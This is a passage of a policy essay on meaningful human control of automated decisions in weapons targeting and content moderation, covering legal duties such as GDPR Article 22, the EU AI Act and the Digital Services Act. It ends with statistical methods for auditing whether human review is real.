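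Less is known about individual decisions in the 2026 war against Iran. Neither Kahn and colleagues' account of the Maven system nor the Pentagon's assurance that its AI does not strike targets autonomously shows how long people examined each proposal or how many they rejected. AI assisted the targeting, but it remains unclear whether people reviewed its proposals carefully or only nominally, or whether the software caused any particular mistaken strike.

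Workload gives some idea of what a military would need to disclose. If twenty people each work ten hours a day and receive 1,000 proposals a day between them, they have an average of 12 minutes for each one. That may be enough to confirm that a known radar is still in place, but is probably too little to find out who lives in a house. If the commander limits them to 100 proposals a day, they have an average of two hours for each.

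### Why an approval can involve less judgement than a limit

The officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds is formally in the loop, but may exercise far less judgement than a commander who spends two hours deciding whether to release an autonomous weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea. Nobody approves the weapon's final engagement, but the commander studies shipping routes beforehand, limits the search to half an hour and restricts the targets to types of warship that the enemy operates.

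In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes (2021) ask whether human control should refer to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which people use it. They deny that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without awareness of the situation, amounts to substantive control. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets without any human oversight at the time.

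The commander judges a class of targets, never the particular ship or the people on board, so nobody may notice if a hospital ship enters the area ten minutes after launch. The officer, however hurried, at least has a chance to reject a particular target.

Whether a careful limit protects people better than a hurried approval depends on how much can change after launch, as with the column of refugees on the road. In an empty sea, over half an hour, the limit may protect them better. In a town it may not, but the officer's 20-second review won't protect them either if the officer sees only a name and a score.

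### Two scales of human control

Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, divides human control of weapons into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
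5. A program selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepts level 1, and level 2 if people have enough time and few distractions. He rejects the other three. He bases this view on the distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slower deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes, favour suggestions they have already received and ignore missing evidence. For example, someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

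This psychology fits the *Vincennes* well, even though no machine proposed the target. The crew found the aircraft, decided what it was and fired, which looks like level 1. But Sharkey's level 1 also requires full awareness of the situation and enough time to deliberate, and the crew had neither. Sharkey uses the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to illustrate the danger of a hurried veto at level 4, but Central Command's finding that the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado suggests something closer to level 3.

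In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt these levels with small changes but do not apply the same minimum to every weapon. They want human control to serve three purposes: preventing a malfunction from harming civilians, making someone accountable, and keeping decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. They argue that levels 1 and 2 should be the default, and that states could agree on exceptions.

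Each exception would be an "if-then" rule that sets the level of control according to what the weapon attacks or defends, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon defends a base with people inside, level 4 may be enough. Level 3 may be enough for a military objective that people have already chosen and located, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough in a simple environment such as a desert or the high seas, if someone confirms that no civilians are there. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering or learned decision-making, call for more control. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5.

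They also reject a Dutch proposal that treats decisions during planning as sufficient human control. They think it helps little with targets that appear during the mission and leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch, even when civilians are nearby.

The two scales give these results in three cases:

| Case | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| Defending an occupied base against missiles | Levels 1 or 2 only | Level 4 may be enough |
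| A loitering munition looking for vehicles on a road | Levels 1 or 2 only | Levels 1 or 2; level 3 if someone confirms that no civilians are present |
| An attack on people in a town | Level 1, or level 2 with time to deliberate | Levels 1 or 2 |

**Missile defence.** Sharkey's limit would leave a base unable to respond to the fast missile in the time budget. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this by allowing level 4, but with twelve fast missiles the supervisor would have less than a second for each. The supervisor could not use the veto in practice, so the system would in effect be at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise the difficulty in a footnote and suggest special rules for defences that must react faster than people can.

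Such rules could use differences in speed. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, or 195 metres per second. A system that acted alone only against objects faster than 280 metres per second would have left the airliner to human judgement, while still reacting immediately to both missiles in the example. It would also leave slow drones to an operator, who would have more time, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 km. The threshold would not protect a fast military jet, so the system would still need a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft.

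**Loitering munitions.** The two scales agree more closely on these weapons, and for good reason. Israel's Harpy NG can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a hospital, which the munition may not recognise. An operator who must approve each strike could notice the hospital if the video link works and shows enough of the surroundings. If the enemy jams the link, the munition should break off the attack.

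The scales are less convincing for a munition with very narrow limits. Suppose it can attack only radars on an uninhabited military range and can search for only ten minutes. If it attacks without an operator's approval, it is at level 5, which both scales forbid. Yet it may endanger fewer civilians than a level 3 weapon whose operator spends seconds on each target in a busy area. An exception might be reasonable, but a loosely defined one would soon cover much larger areas. British forces faced a related problem with the Brimstone missile, which could search for targets by itself within a designated area. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

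**People in a town.** Both scales require a person to choose the target, and human judgement is most useful here. Fighters may look like civilians, and someone who was alone a minute ago may now be standing next to a child. The attacker needs to see the surroundings shortly before the strike and be able to abort it.

A state could still misuse the exception for targets that people have already chosen. It might treat a list of names generated by a program as the result of planning, and ask an operator only to confirm each person's location. If nobody had examined why each name was on the list, no human would have made the decision that justified the lower level of control. So the exception should apply only if a person used independent evidence to select each target.

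Lack of time is also a weaker excuse in a town than on a base under missile attack. Unless the people under attack pose an immediate threat, the attacker can usually wait, look again or let the target go.

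## How legal duties to involve humans change system design

Companies and armed forces design their systems with the law in mind, so a rule about human involvement can change a system in ways its drafters never considered. Crootof and colleagues show that law already affects, often by accident, whether people take part in many automated decisions. Some of the rules are older than the software, and few specify the person's role.

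### How law puts people into loops and takes them out

Some laws explicitly require a person to take part in a decision. In Colorado, when a government agency uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal effects, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. Other laws have the same effect without mentioning software. For example, only certain professionals can write prescriptions, so a program can recommend a drug but can't prescribe it.

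More often, the law places fewer requirements on a system that includes a person than on one that does not. In the United States, software that advises health professionals usually does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration if the professional can examine the basis for the advice. Duke University built a program called Sepsis Watch to warn hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. The developers say they worked closely with regulators to make sure it counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, which is clear evidence that they designed it to fit an exemption. The exemption also depends on the designer's intent, so the software may qualify even if doctors in practice accept whatever it recommends.

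Involving a person can also protect a decision from legal challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully argued in court that a secret algorithm for rating their work denied them due process, because they could not find out how it produced the ratings. Crootof and colleagues think such cases are harder to win when an official takes part in the decision.

The same kind of calculation can lead designers to remove people. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept human oversight of the material it collected to a minimum, on the theory that a computer's analysis was not a "search" under the Constitution. YouTube is said to automate copyright removals partly because a human reviewer would have greater legal duties and might have to consider whether the copying was fair use. Where the law does not address human involvement, designers usually decide based on speed and cost. For example, trading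 firms do not have a person approve each high-frequency trade, because no regulator requires it.

Crootof and colleagues found no law that forbids human involvement, but liability could have nearly the same effect. Three other scholars predict that once medical software performs well enough, following it will become the standard of care, and a doctor who overrules it and is wrong will risk a lawsuit. The doctor would stay in the loop but have good reason never to overrule the software.

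### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do well in air traffic control. Machines were better at repetitive work, for example, and people at improvising. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Lawmakers often add a person to an automated system because classifiers miss context that people understand. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the MABA-MABA trap because it leaves out how the machine changes the person's job. A moderator who used to read every post now watches a classifier for mistakes, and people are bad at paying constant attention to something that rarely goes wrong. The moderator also gets less practice at judging ordinary posts, but still has to judge the hardest ones.

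The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how a person and a machine can fail together. Operators made an apparent error by taking steps that uncovered the reactor core. However, an instrument wrongly showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core, so greater vigilance would not have given them that reading.

Boeing first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found a flaw in MCAS, an automatic flight-control system. Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about MCAS, so the training materials told pilots too little about it. The company had also rejected a warning light that would have come on if MCAS failed to activate. The pilots were supposed to take over when the automation failed, but they were not prepared to deal with MCAS.

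Distrust of a machine can be dangerous too. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain* often ran its new steering system in manual mode because the system kept failing. He did not know that this switched off several safeguards, and their absence made the ship's collision possible. A rule that only told operators to be more sceptical could have the same result.

All three examples are disasters, so they cannot show how often adding a person makes a system worse. Pilots and reactor operators also prevent accidents, but those cases attract less attention. The examples do show that investigators can miss the cause if they ask only whether the human or the machine was at fault.

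### Regulating the whole system

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the person's role and then regulate the machine, the person and the organisation together. They offer three American models.

- **Railways.** The rules for automatic train control are very detailed. Designers must keep the operator involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, give warning before the operator has to act, and put urgent information in the centre of the display. Companies must also write down what they assume about human performance, so that they can later compare it with what happens in service.
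- **Nuclear reactors.** The regulations ask for control rooms that reflect the latest research on how people use machines. The details are in separate guidelines, which run to 563 pages.
- **Medical devices.** For some devices, manufacturers must show by testing that the intended users can operate them effectively. The guidance says little about what a screen should look like, because devices and their users vary so much.

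Moderation software is probably closest to medical devices. Platforms differ widely and change their tools often, so a rule about screen layout would soon be out of date. Missile defence is more like a control room. It has few designs and trained crews, so detailed rules are more realistic. A rule could, for example, have required the change to ships' displays that Admiral Crowe wanted after the loss of Flight 655.

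How a choice is presented matters as much as the choice itself. Chiodo and colleagues compare asking someone twenty yes-or-no questions with showing them a list of every possible combination of answers. Mathematically, both can give the person the same control, but the list would have more than a million entries. A law that guarantees a reviewer "options" could therefore lead to a system that nobody can use.

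This kind of regulation is expensive. Crootof and colleagues concede that it may be less justified where mistakes don't injure or kill anyone. They also don't compare accident rates under stricter and looser rules. A small discussion forum could not follow hundreds of pages of guidance and would not need to for most of its decisions.

### A duty triggered by solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The company must then provide safeguards, which usually include the right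 to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add someone who approves what the software has decided. Some scholars read the article as not applying if a human is even nominally involved. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018. Their guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

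Chiodo and colleagues point out that a machine could also fake human involvement by presenting a person with a series of pointless questions, or by ignoring the answers. Its records would show an active reviewer, even though that person had no influence on the result.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had taken part, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated. The case documents how the review worked, but Uber may not have set it up with Article 22 of the GDPR in mind.

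Companies can also keep a person at the last step and automate an earlier one. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, warned that Article 22 seemed to cover only the final decision. If one company calculates a credit score and a bank employee then refuses the loan, the employee appears to have made the decision, even if they gave it little thought.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom the lender then rejected. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also noted that a narrower reading would leave the applicant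 without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

After this ruling, a score can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee is involved in the decision. A lender could respond by giving staff more information and more freedom to depart from the score. Or it could tell them to write down a few other factors while they keep following the score as before. So far, we can only predict which response will be more common.

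Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The same Act made automation easier. Companies no longer need one of the EU's three grounds to automate most significant decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must instead tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. This may discourage nominal review more than the new definition does, because a company gains less by pretending a person was involved. But humans may consider fewer people's cases before the decision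 takes effect.

Article 22 of the GDPR is more likely to apply when a platform's software closes a trader's account than when it removes a joke. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a risk score might itself count as the decision to close the account if moderators almost always act on it. People whom an army's software scores as possible targets have no similar protection, because the GDPR does not cover national defence.

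### An exemption for semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and some operator-supervised ones, from its review by senior officials. A manufacturer that wants to avoid months of uncertainty therefore has a reason to have the operator select the target, or to add a screen from which someone can stop the weapon.

These features do not always give people more control. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that semi-autonomous weapons include "fire-and-forget" missiles. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches one, and after some distance the missile switches on its own sensor, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar may be on the roof of a school.

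A drone might select its own targets but send back video and let an operator call off each attack. Such a drone is autonomous and would normally need senior review, unless it fits an exemption for defensive or non-lethal weapons. The missile would not need review, although nobody can stop it. If manufacturers designed only to avoid the review, they might choose the weapon that allows less intervention.

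It can also be easy to move a weapon from one category to the other. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, people remain involved in attacks often because of hardware limits, but sometimes only because of a software choice. One example is the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can carry out an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. It would probably be semi-autonomous under the American definitions. An update that let it select targets as well would make it autonomous without changing its appearance.

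No public evidence seems to show that a manufacturer chose a design to avoid the senior review. States keep most of their weapons reviews secret, and the armed forces may want an operator for reasons unrelated to the review. The review's effect on design is therefore a prediction, though Sepsis Watch makes it plausible.

Faster reviews would make an exemption less valuable, and the Pentagon has begun speeding up reviews of counter-drone weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to complete legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation.

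The order gives manufacturers a reason to reuse designs that have already passed, which could improve safety if those designs are well understood. It also gives them a reason to describe a change as minor. For example, an official with ten days to review an update meant to detect smaller drones may struggle to discover that it has made the weapon more likely to fire at birds or light aircraft.

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, not just whether it is autonomous. If legal duties increased gradually with autonomy, a manufacturer would gain little from a small design change that moved a weapon across a legal threshold. But officials would have to measure autonomy, which is harder than answering yes or no.

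Software that only recommends targets may fall outside definitions of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has focused its definition on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build and train systems that recommend targets, even though a recommendation can lead to a death.

The Pentagon says its new network of AI agents will keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Both can be true, but if software speeds up the other steps while human judgement takes as long as before, the obvious way to save more time is to shorten the time for human judgement.

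### A duty that begins with a complaint

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to involve qualified staff when users complain about a decision. Each complaint costs money to handle. Platforms design the complaint form, and the number of complaints depends partly on how easy the form is to use, so platforms have some control over how much human review they must provide.

In its preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025, the European Commission objected to the design of the company's reporting and appeals tools. It said users could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals. It also found that Facebook and Instagram seemed to make illegal content hard to report, because users had to go through unnecessary steps and the interface appeared to use "dark patterns", which are designs that confuse people or discourage them from doing what they want. Meta denied breaking the law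 and said it had changed the tools to comply.

These findings describe what the forms did and don't establish why Meta designed them that way. A clumsy form may result from neglect. An extra question can also have a good purpose, such as discouraging false reports or helping a moderator find the right post.

The invented platform from the earlier example received 27,200 appeals and corrected 5,600 wrongful removals. Suppose a longer form makes half of all complainants give up. Or suppose the platform adds a box for explanations, which raises the moderators' catch rate from 70 to 85 per cent.

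| Complaint form | Complaints reviewed | Wrongful removals corrected | Complaints that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27,200 | 5,600 | 23% |
| Extra steps | 13,600 | 2,800 | 23% |
| Box for explanations | 27,200 | 6,800 | 27% |

The last column includes the harmful posts that moderators restore by mistake. The longer form halves both the platform's work and the number of corrections, but the success rate stays the same. A regulator who looked only at that rate would miss the harm. The number of users who abandoned a complaint would be more useful.

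A good form can be short. The woman who quoted a threat she had received could answer one question, whether the words were her own, and the moderator would have the fact that the classifier missed. A form that made her find the relevant law and upload documents would favour people with time, confidence and a good command of the language.

### Liability for the last person to act

When an automated system causes harm, courts and investigators often start by examining the last person who acted. A company can reduce its risk by leaving the formal decision to someone else. It might call the output a recommendation, ask the user to confirm it, or hand control back to them in an emergency.

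The operator can then become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish developed the idea partly from Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where poor exchange of information between the system and its operators also contributed. Crootof and colleagues suggest that "legal crumple zone" would be just as accurate. A person needs only enough formal control to be liable, whether or not they could have prevented the harm.

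In medicine, a doctor who follows an algorithm's wrong diagnosis is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law is unsettled. This encourages developers to sell systems that advise doctors instead of making the diagnosis. IDx-DR is a rare exception. It makes a diagnosis without a doctor who could be held liable for its mistakes, so its maker carries malpractice insurance.

Liability can also discourage reviewers from using a power the law gives them. Many US states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before prescribing or supplying controlled drugs. The company behind NarxCare, one such system, insists that its score does not replace a doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score could face prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the system wrongly flags some cancer patients, whose doctors most need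 to be free to disagree with the score.

It is well documented that operators take the blame. In the *McCain* case, the Navy charged the captain, but nobody responsible for the steering system is known to have faced consequences. There is less evidence that designers add a person to shift liability, and few would admit it. Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators require designers to state what they expect the person to do. A company that said its operator was there to correct errors would then find it harder to defend a system that gave the operator one second to act.

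Making it clearer who is responsible for a decision may make the decision harder to explain. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more a person and a machine work through a decision together, the easier it is to explain the result and the harder it is to say who caused it. If an analyst spends two hours questioning a program about a possible target, both have shaped the conclusion. If an officer merely approves the program's choice, the officer is easy to name, but the approval reveals little about why the program chose that target. A law designed mainly to ensure that someone can be named could therefore favour the arrangement in which that person has the least influence.

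### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to regulating the whole system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
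- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

To meet these requirements, a company has to hire someone to approve results and also build the display and controls that person needs. The weakest requirement is the one on automation bias, because people can know about the bias and still show it. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had only limited effects.

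Crootof and colleagues criticised the first draft of the Act, published in 2021, for making nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The draft required providers to build the system for oversight, but it did not require the organisations using the system to train the overseers or give them any authority. The final Act partly corrects this in Article 26, which requires those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act still sets no general limits on workload, so an employer could give a well-trained overseer more cases than they can examine.

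Chiodo and colleagues object that Article 14, like Article 22 of the GDPR, oversimplifies human involvement by overlooking how much the possible arrangements differ. Someone who can only let a machine proceed or stop it may be especially prone to fatigue and automation bias, or may lack the courage to intervene.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 200 are wrong, and each checker catches 70 per cent of the wrong matches and rejects 3 per cent of the correct ones. One checker would let 60 wrong matches through and reject 24 correct ones. If two checkers both had to confirm each match and made their mistakes independently, they would let only 18 wrong matches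 through but reject 47 correct ones.

The two-person check would lose much of its benefit if the second checker saw the first one's approval and trusted it, so the software should hide the first answer until both people have decided. The Act lets EU or national law waive the check if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

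Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply to either of the main fields compared here. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation. Article 14's effects in other fields can still only be predicted, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

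Platforms and armed forces could also adopt a stop function that puts an automated system into a safe state. A platform could do this easily, since switching off a faulty classifier leaves posts online until someone reviews them. An armed force would first have to decide what a safe state is. A loitering munition might fly to an empty area and disarm itself, but if a gun defending a base stops during an attack, the next rocket will land.

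## How to check that human review is real

A record that a reviewer clicked "approve" looks the same whether they studied the case or barely glanced at it. To tell the difference, an auditor can first check whether reviewers are able to change the machine's decisions, then measure whether they change the right ones.

### Four questions about the reviewer's position

The auditor should ask these questions while watching reviewers work, because a manual may describe conditions that nobody has.

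**Does the reviewer have independent information?** The auditor can list what the machine used and what the reviewer can see, then look for useful information that only the reviewer has.

**Is there enough time?** A moderator who clears 2,160 posts in six hours spends an average of ten seconds on each. If many of those posts are two-minute videos, the moderator can't be watching most of them to the end.

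The simplest way to test whether a reviewer can overrule an automated decision is to have one do it and follow the case. If a moderator restores a post and another program removes it again an hour later, the moderator had no real authority.

**Are reviewers penalized for overruling the machine?** The penalty may be small and unofficial. For example, a moderator with a quota will learn to agree with the machine if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation. The auditor can compare the appraisals of staff who overrule often with those of staff who rarely do, and ask what happened to the last few people whose overrides turned out to be wrong.

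A reviewer who lacks information, time or authority reviews in name only, and an auditor can conclude this without statistics. But people can also review badly when they have all three, so the auditor still has to measure results.

### What the override rate can and cannot reveal

The override rate is the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers change. Most organisations can get it from their records. Suppose a machine errs in 4 per cent of cases and its reviewers override 0.5 per cent. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 400 errors and the reviewers make 50 changes. Even if every change corrected an error, the reviewers caught only one error in eight. The share of errors that reviewers catch cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the machine's error rate.

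A high override rate doesn't prove that review works, either. The moderators in the earlier example caught 70 per cent of errors and wrongly overturned 3 per cent of correct decisions. If they reviewed the same machine's decisions, they would override 5.7 per cent of them, and slightly more than half of those overrides would be mistakes.

If nobody knows the machine's error rate, a low override rate may mean that the machine makes few errors or that the reviewer approves almost everything, right or wrong. In both systems in the table, reviewers change 50 of every 10,000 decisions.

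| | Good machine, careful reviewer | Poor machine, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 10 | 10 |
| **Override rate** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Errors left at the end | 20 | 370 |
| Expected catches among 100 planted errors | 80 | 10 |

### Planting errors

The last row shows how to tell the two systems apart. The auditor puts unmarked cases with known wrong answers into the reviewers' queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. The difference between 80 and 10 is so large that even 20 planted errors would probably reveal it.

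If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 per cent. That range can be too wide to show whether review helps. Suppose the classifier errs in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewers' false reversal rate is 3 per cent. Reviewing everything then reduces the total number of mistakes if they catch 70 per cent of errors, but increases it if they catch 50 per cent. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors.

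The auditor also needs cases in which the machine is known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. If reviewers overturn 30 of 1,000 correct decisions, their false reversal rate is probably between 2 and 4 per cent. With both rates, the auditor can work backwards to the machine's own error rate:

*e* = (*o* − *s*) / (*d* − *s*)

where *o* is the override rate, *d* the catch rate and *s* the false reversal rate. An override rate of 5.7 per cent, a catch rate of 70 per cent and a false reversal rate of 3 per cent give an error rate of about 4 per cent.

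These results depend on how well the planted cases resemble real ones. Obvious errors will make the reviewers look too good, so the best source is a stock of past mistakes that experts have confirmed. Planting too many errors also makes them look too good, because people notice errors more readily when errors are common. Adding 100 to the good machine's 10,000 decisions would triple its error rate, so it would be better to spread them over 100,000. Staff can know that tests take place as long as they don't know which cases are tests. A planted error must never take effect, so the system has to cancel any wrongful removal that a moderator approves.

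### Time per case and blind agreement

An average review time doesn't show how a moderator divided that time among cases. A moderator who averages one minute per case may sensibly spend five minutes on each of ten hard cases and approve the other 90 in about half a minute each, or may spend a minute on every case regardless of length. The auditor should compare review times for short and long posts, and for approved and rejected cases. If a moderator approves a long video before it could have finished playing, the auditor should find out why.

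The auditor can also give a sample of cases to equally skilled reviewers who cannot see the machine's answer. If reviewers who see the answer agree with it 99 per cent of the time, but those who don't see it reach the same result 90 per cent of the time, the answer is probably swaying the first group. Experts still have to settle the disputed cases, since the machine may have been right.

High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of careful review when nearly all cases have the same answer. Two moderators who each upheld a random 95 per cent of removals would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. If two real moderators agree on 92 per cent, they exceed chance by only 1.5 of a possible 9.5 points, or 16 per cent. Statisticians call this proportion Cohen's kappa.

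### Suspicious timing on TikTok and X

People outside a platform cannot see how long a moderator spends on a case, but they can time the replies to their own reports. HateAid's *Rights without reach* describes such a test. Between April 2024 and July 2025, the German organisation, which supports people who face online abuse, sent five large platforms reports of 301 items that its lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal.

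In 2024 TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to decide 62 per cent of the reports it processed and 76 per cent of the complaints. In 2025 it did so for 36 per cent of reports, and many other decisions took an exact multiple of 30 minutes, such as 1 hour 30 minutes. TikTok never gave the notice that the Digital Services Act requires for automated decisions.

Moderators don't finish their work at such regular intervals, so software almost certainly set the timing. This doesn't quite prove that software made the decisions, because a program could hold moderators' decisions and release them on a schedule. The question matters most for the complaints, because the Act forbids platforms from deciding those solely by automated means.

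In a transparency report that HateAid cites, TikTok says that software first checks a reported item against the platform's rules, and that a moderator considers the law only if the software finds no violation. By that account, a moderator should have reviewed every item TikTok refused to remove. TikTok removed only 26 per cent of the items after a first report in 2024, so some of the 30-minute decisions must have been refusals. An auditor with access to TikTok's logs could check who opened each of those cases, and when.

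TikTok does not seem to have explained the pattern publicly. In a reply to an inquiry in June 2024, before these findings came out, it said it was comfortable its reporting tools met the Act's requirements, but did not discuss processing times or automation.

TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess reports from digiQ, a Slovak group, in 2025 and left nearly 80 per cent of the reported content online, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. A median cannot show that the times were uniform, but the pattern HateAid found would produce a similar one. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess digiQ's reports but answered 80 per cent of HateAid's within a day. Results from one country or one set of posts may therefore not hold elsewhere.

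The evidence about X is weaker. X decided 30 per cent of HateAid's reports in under ten minutes, and says that people review all reports and complaints. A moderator can judge a short insult in less than a minute, so people could have reviewed these reports that quickly if the queue was short. X also removed 67 per cent of the items after a first report, more than any other platform in the test. However, HateAid reported only content it considered illegal, so a platform that removed everything anyone reported would have scored 100 per cent.

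### Labels and official audits

Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database and state whether they automated it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million of these records from the second half of 2025. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as non-automated but made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers call implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their transparency reports but did not label a single decision in the database as fully automated. An auditor therefore cannot take a label as evidence that a person reviewed a case.

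The accuracy figures that platforms publish need similar care. YouTube reported that its content moderation software was 98.9 per cent accurate, but that its recall, the share of rule-breaking content it finds, was 0.15 per cent. Both figures can be true because, if almost everything on a platform is harmless, software that flags almost nothing will nearly always be right. For the same reason, a reviewer who always agrees with an accurate machine will have an excellent record but catch none of its errors.

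The largest platforms must undergo an independent audit each year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. Auditors gave negative opinions on complaint handling mostly because of timing, such as a late decision or reply. The audit reports did not consistently disclose how auditors had tested each duty, and some platforms had not published accuracy figures for each language.

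Prompt replies matter to users, but a reviewer can reply promptly without examining the case. X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, according to KPMG, although its auditor gave a negative opinion overall because of the European Commission's investigations. These audits would reveal more about human review if they included planted errors and reported how many were planted and how many were caught.

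### Reversals by dispute bodies

An independent body that reviews a platform's decisions can find mistakes that the platform's own staff share. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, examined the content in 2,907 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

| Type of dispute | Platform decisions overturned after review |
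|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | 35% |

These percentages leave out 7,378 cases that users won by default because the platform did not provide the content. Including them would raise the reversal rate to 88 per cent, but nobody judged whether the platform was right in those cases.

The 59 per cent, like other appeal figures, depends on which cases people bring. Suppose a platform makes a million removals and gets 40,000 wrong. If 50 users with a good case and 50 with a bad one go to a dispute body, the body will overturn half the decisions it reviews, although the platform's error rate is 4 per cent. Campaign groups add to this selection effect. Three of them brought more than 1,000 of the disputes over content left up and won 68 per cent of those they brought.

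Appeals Centre Europe overturned 49 per cent of the TikTok removals it reviewed, while TikTok says it restored fewer than 5 per cent of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. These figures can both be correct because the first covers only removals the Centre reviewed, while the second covers all removals. The second figure may leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

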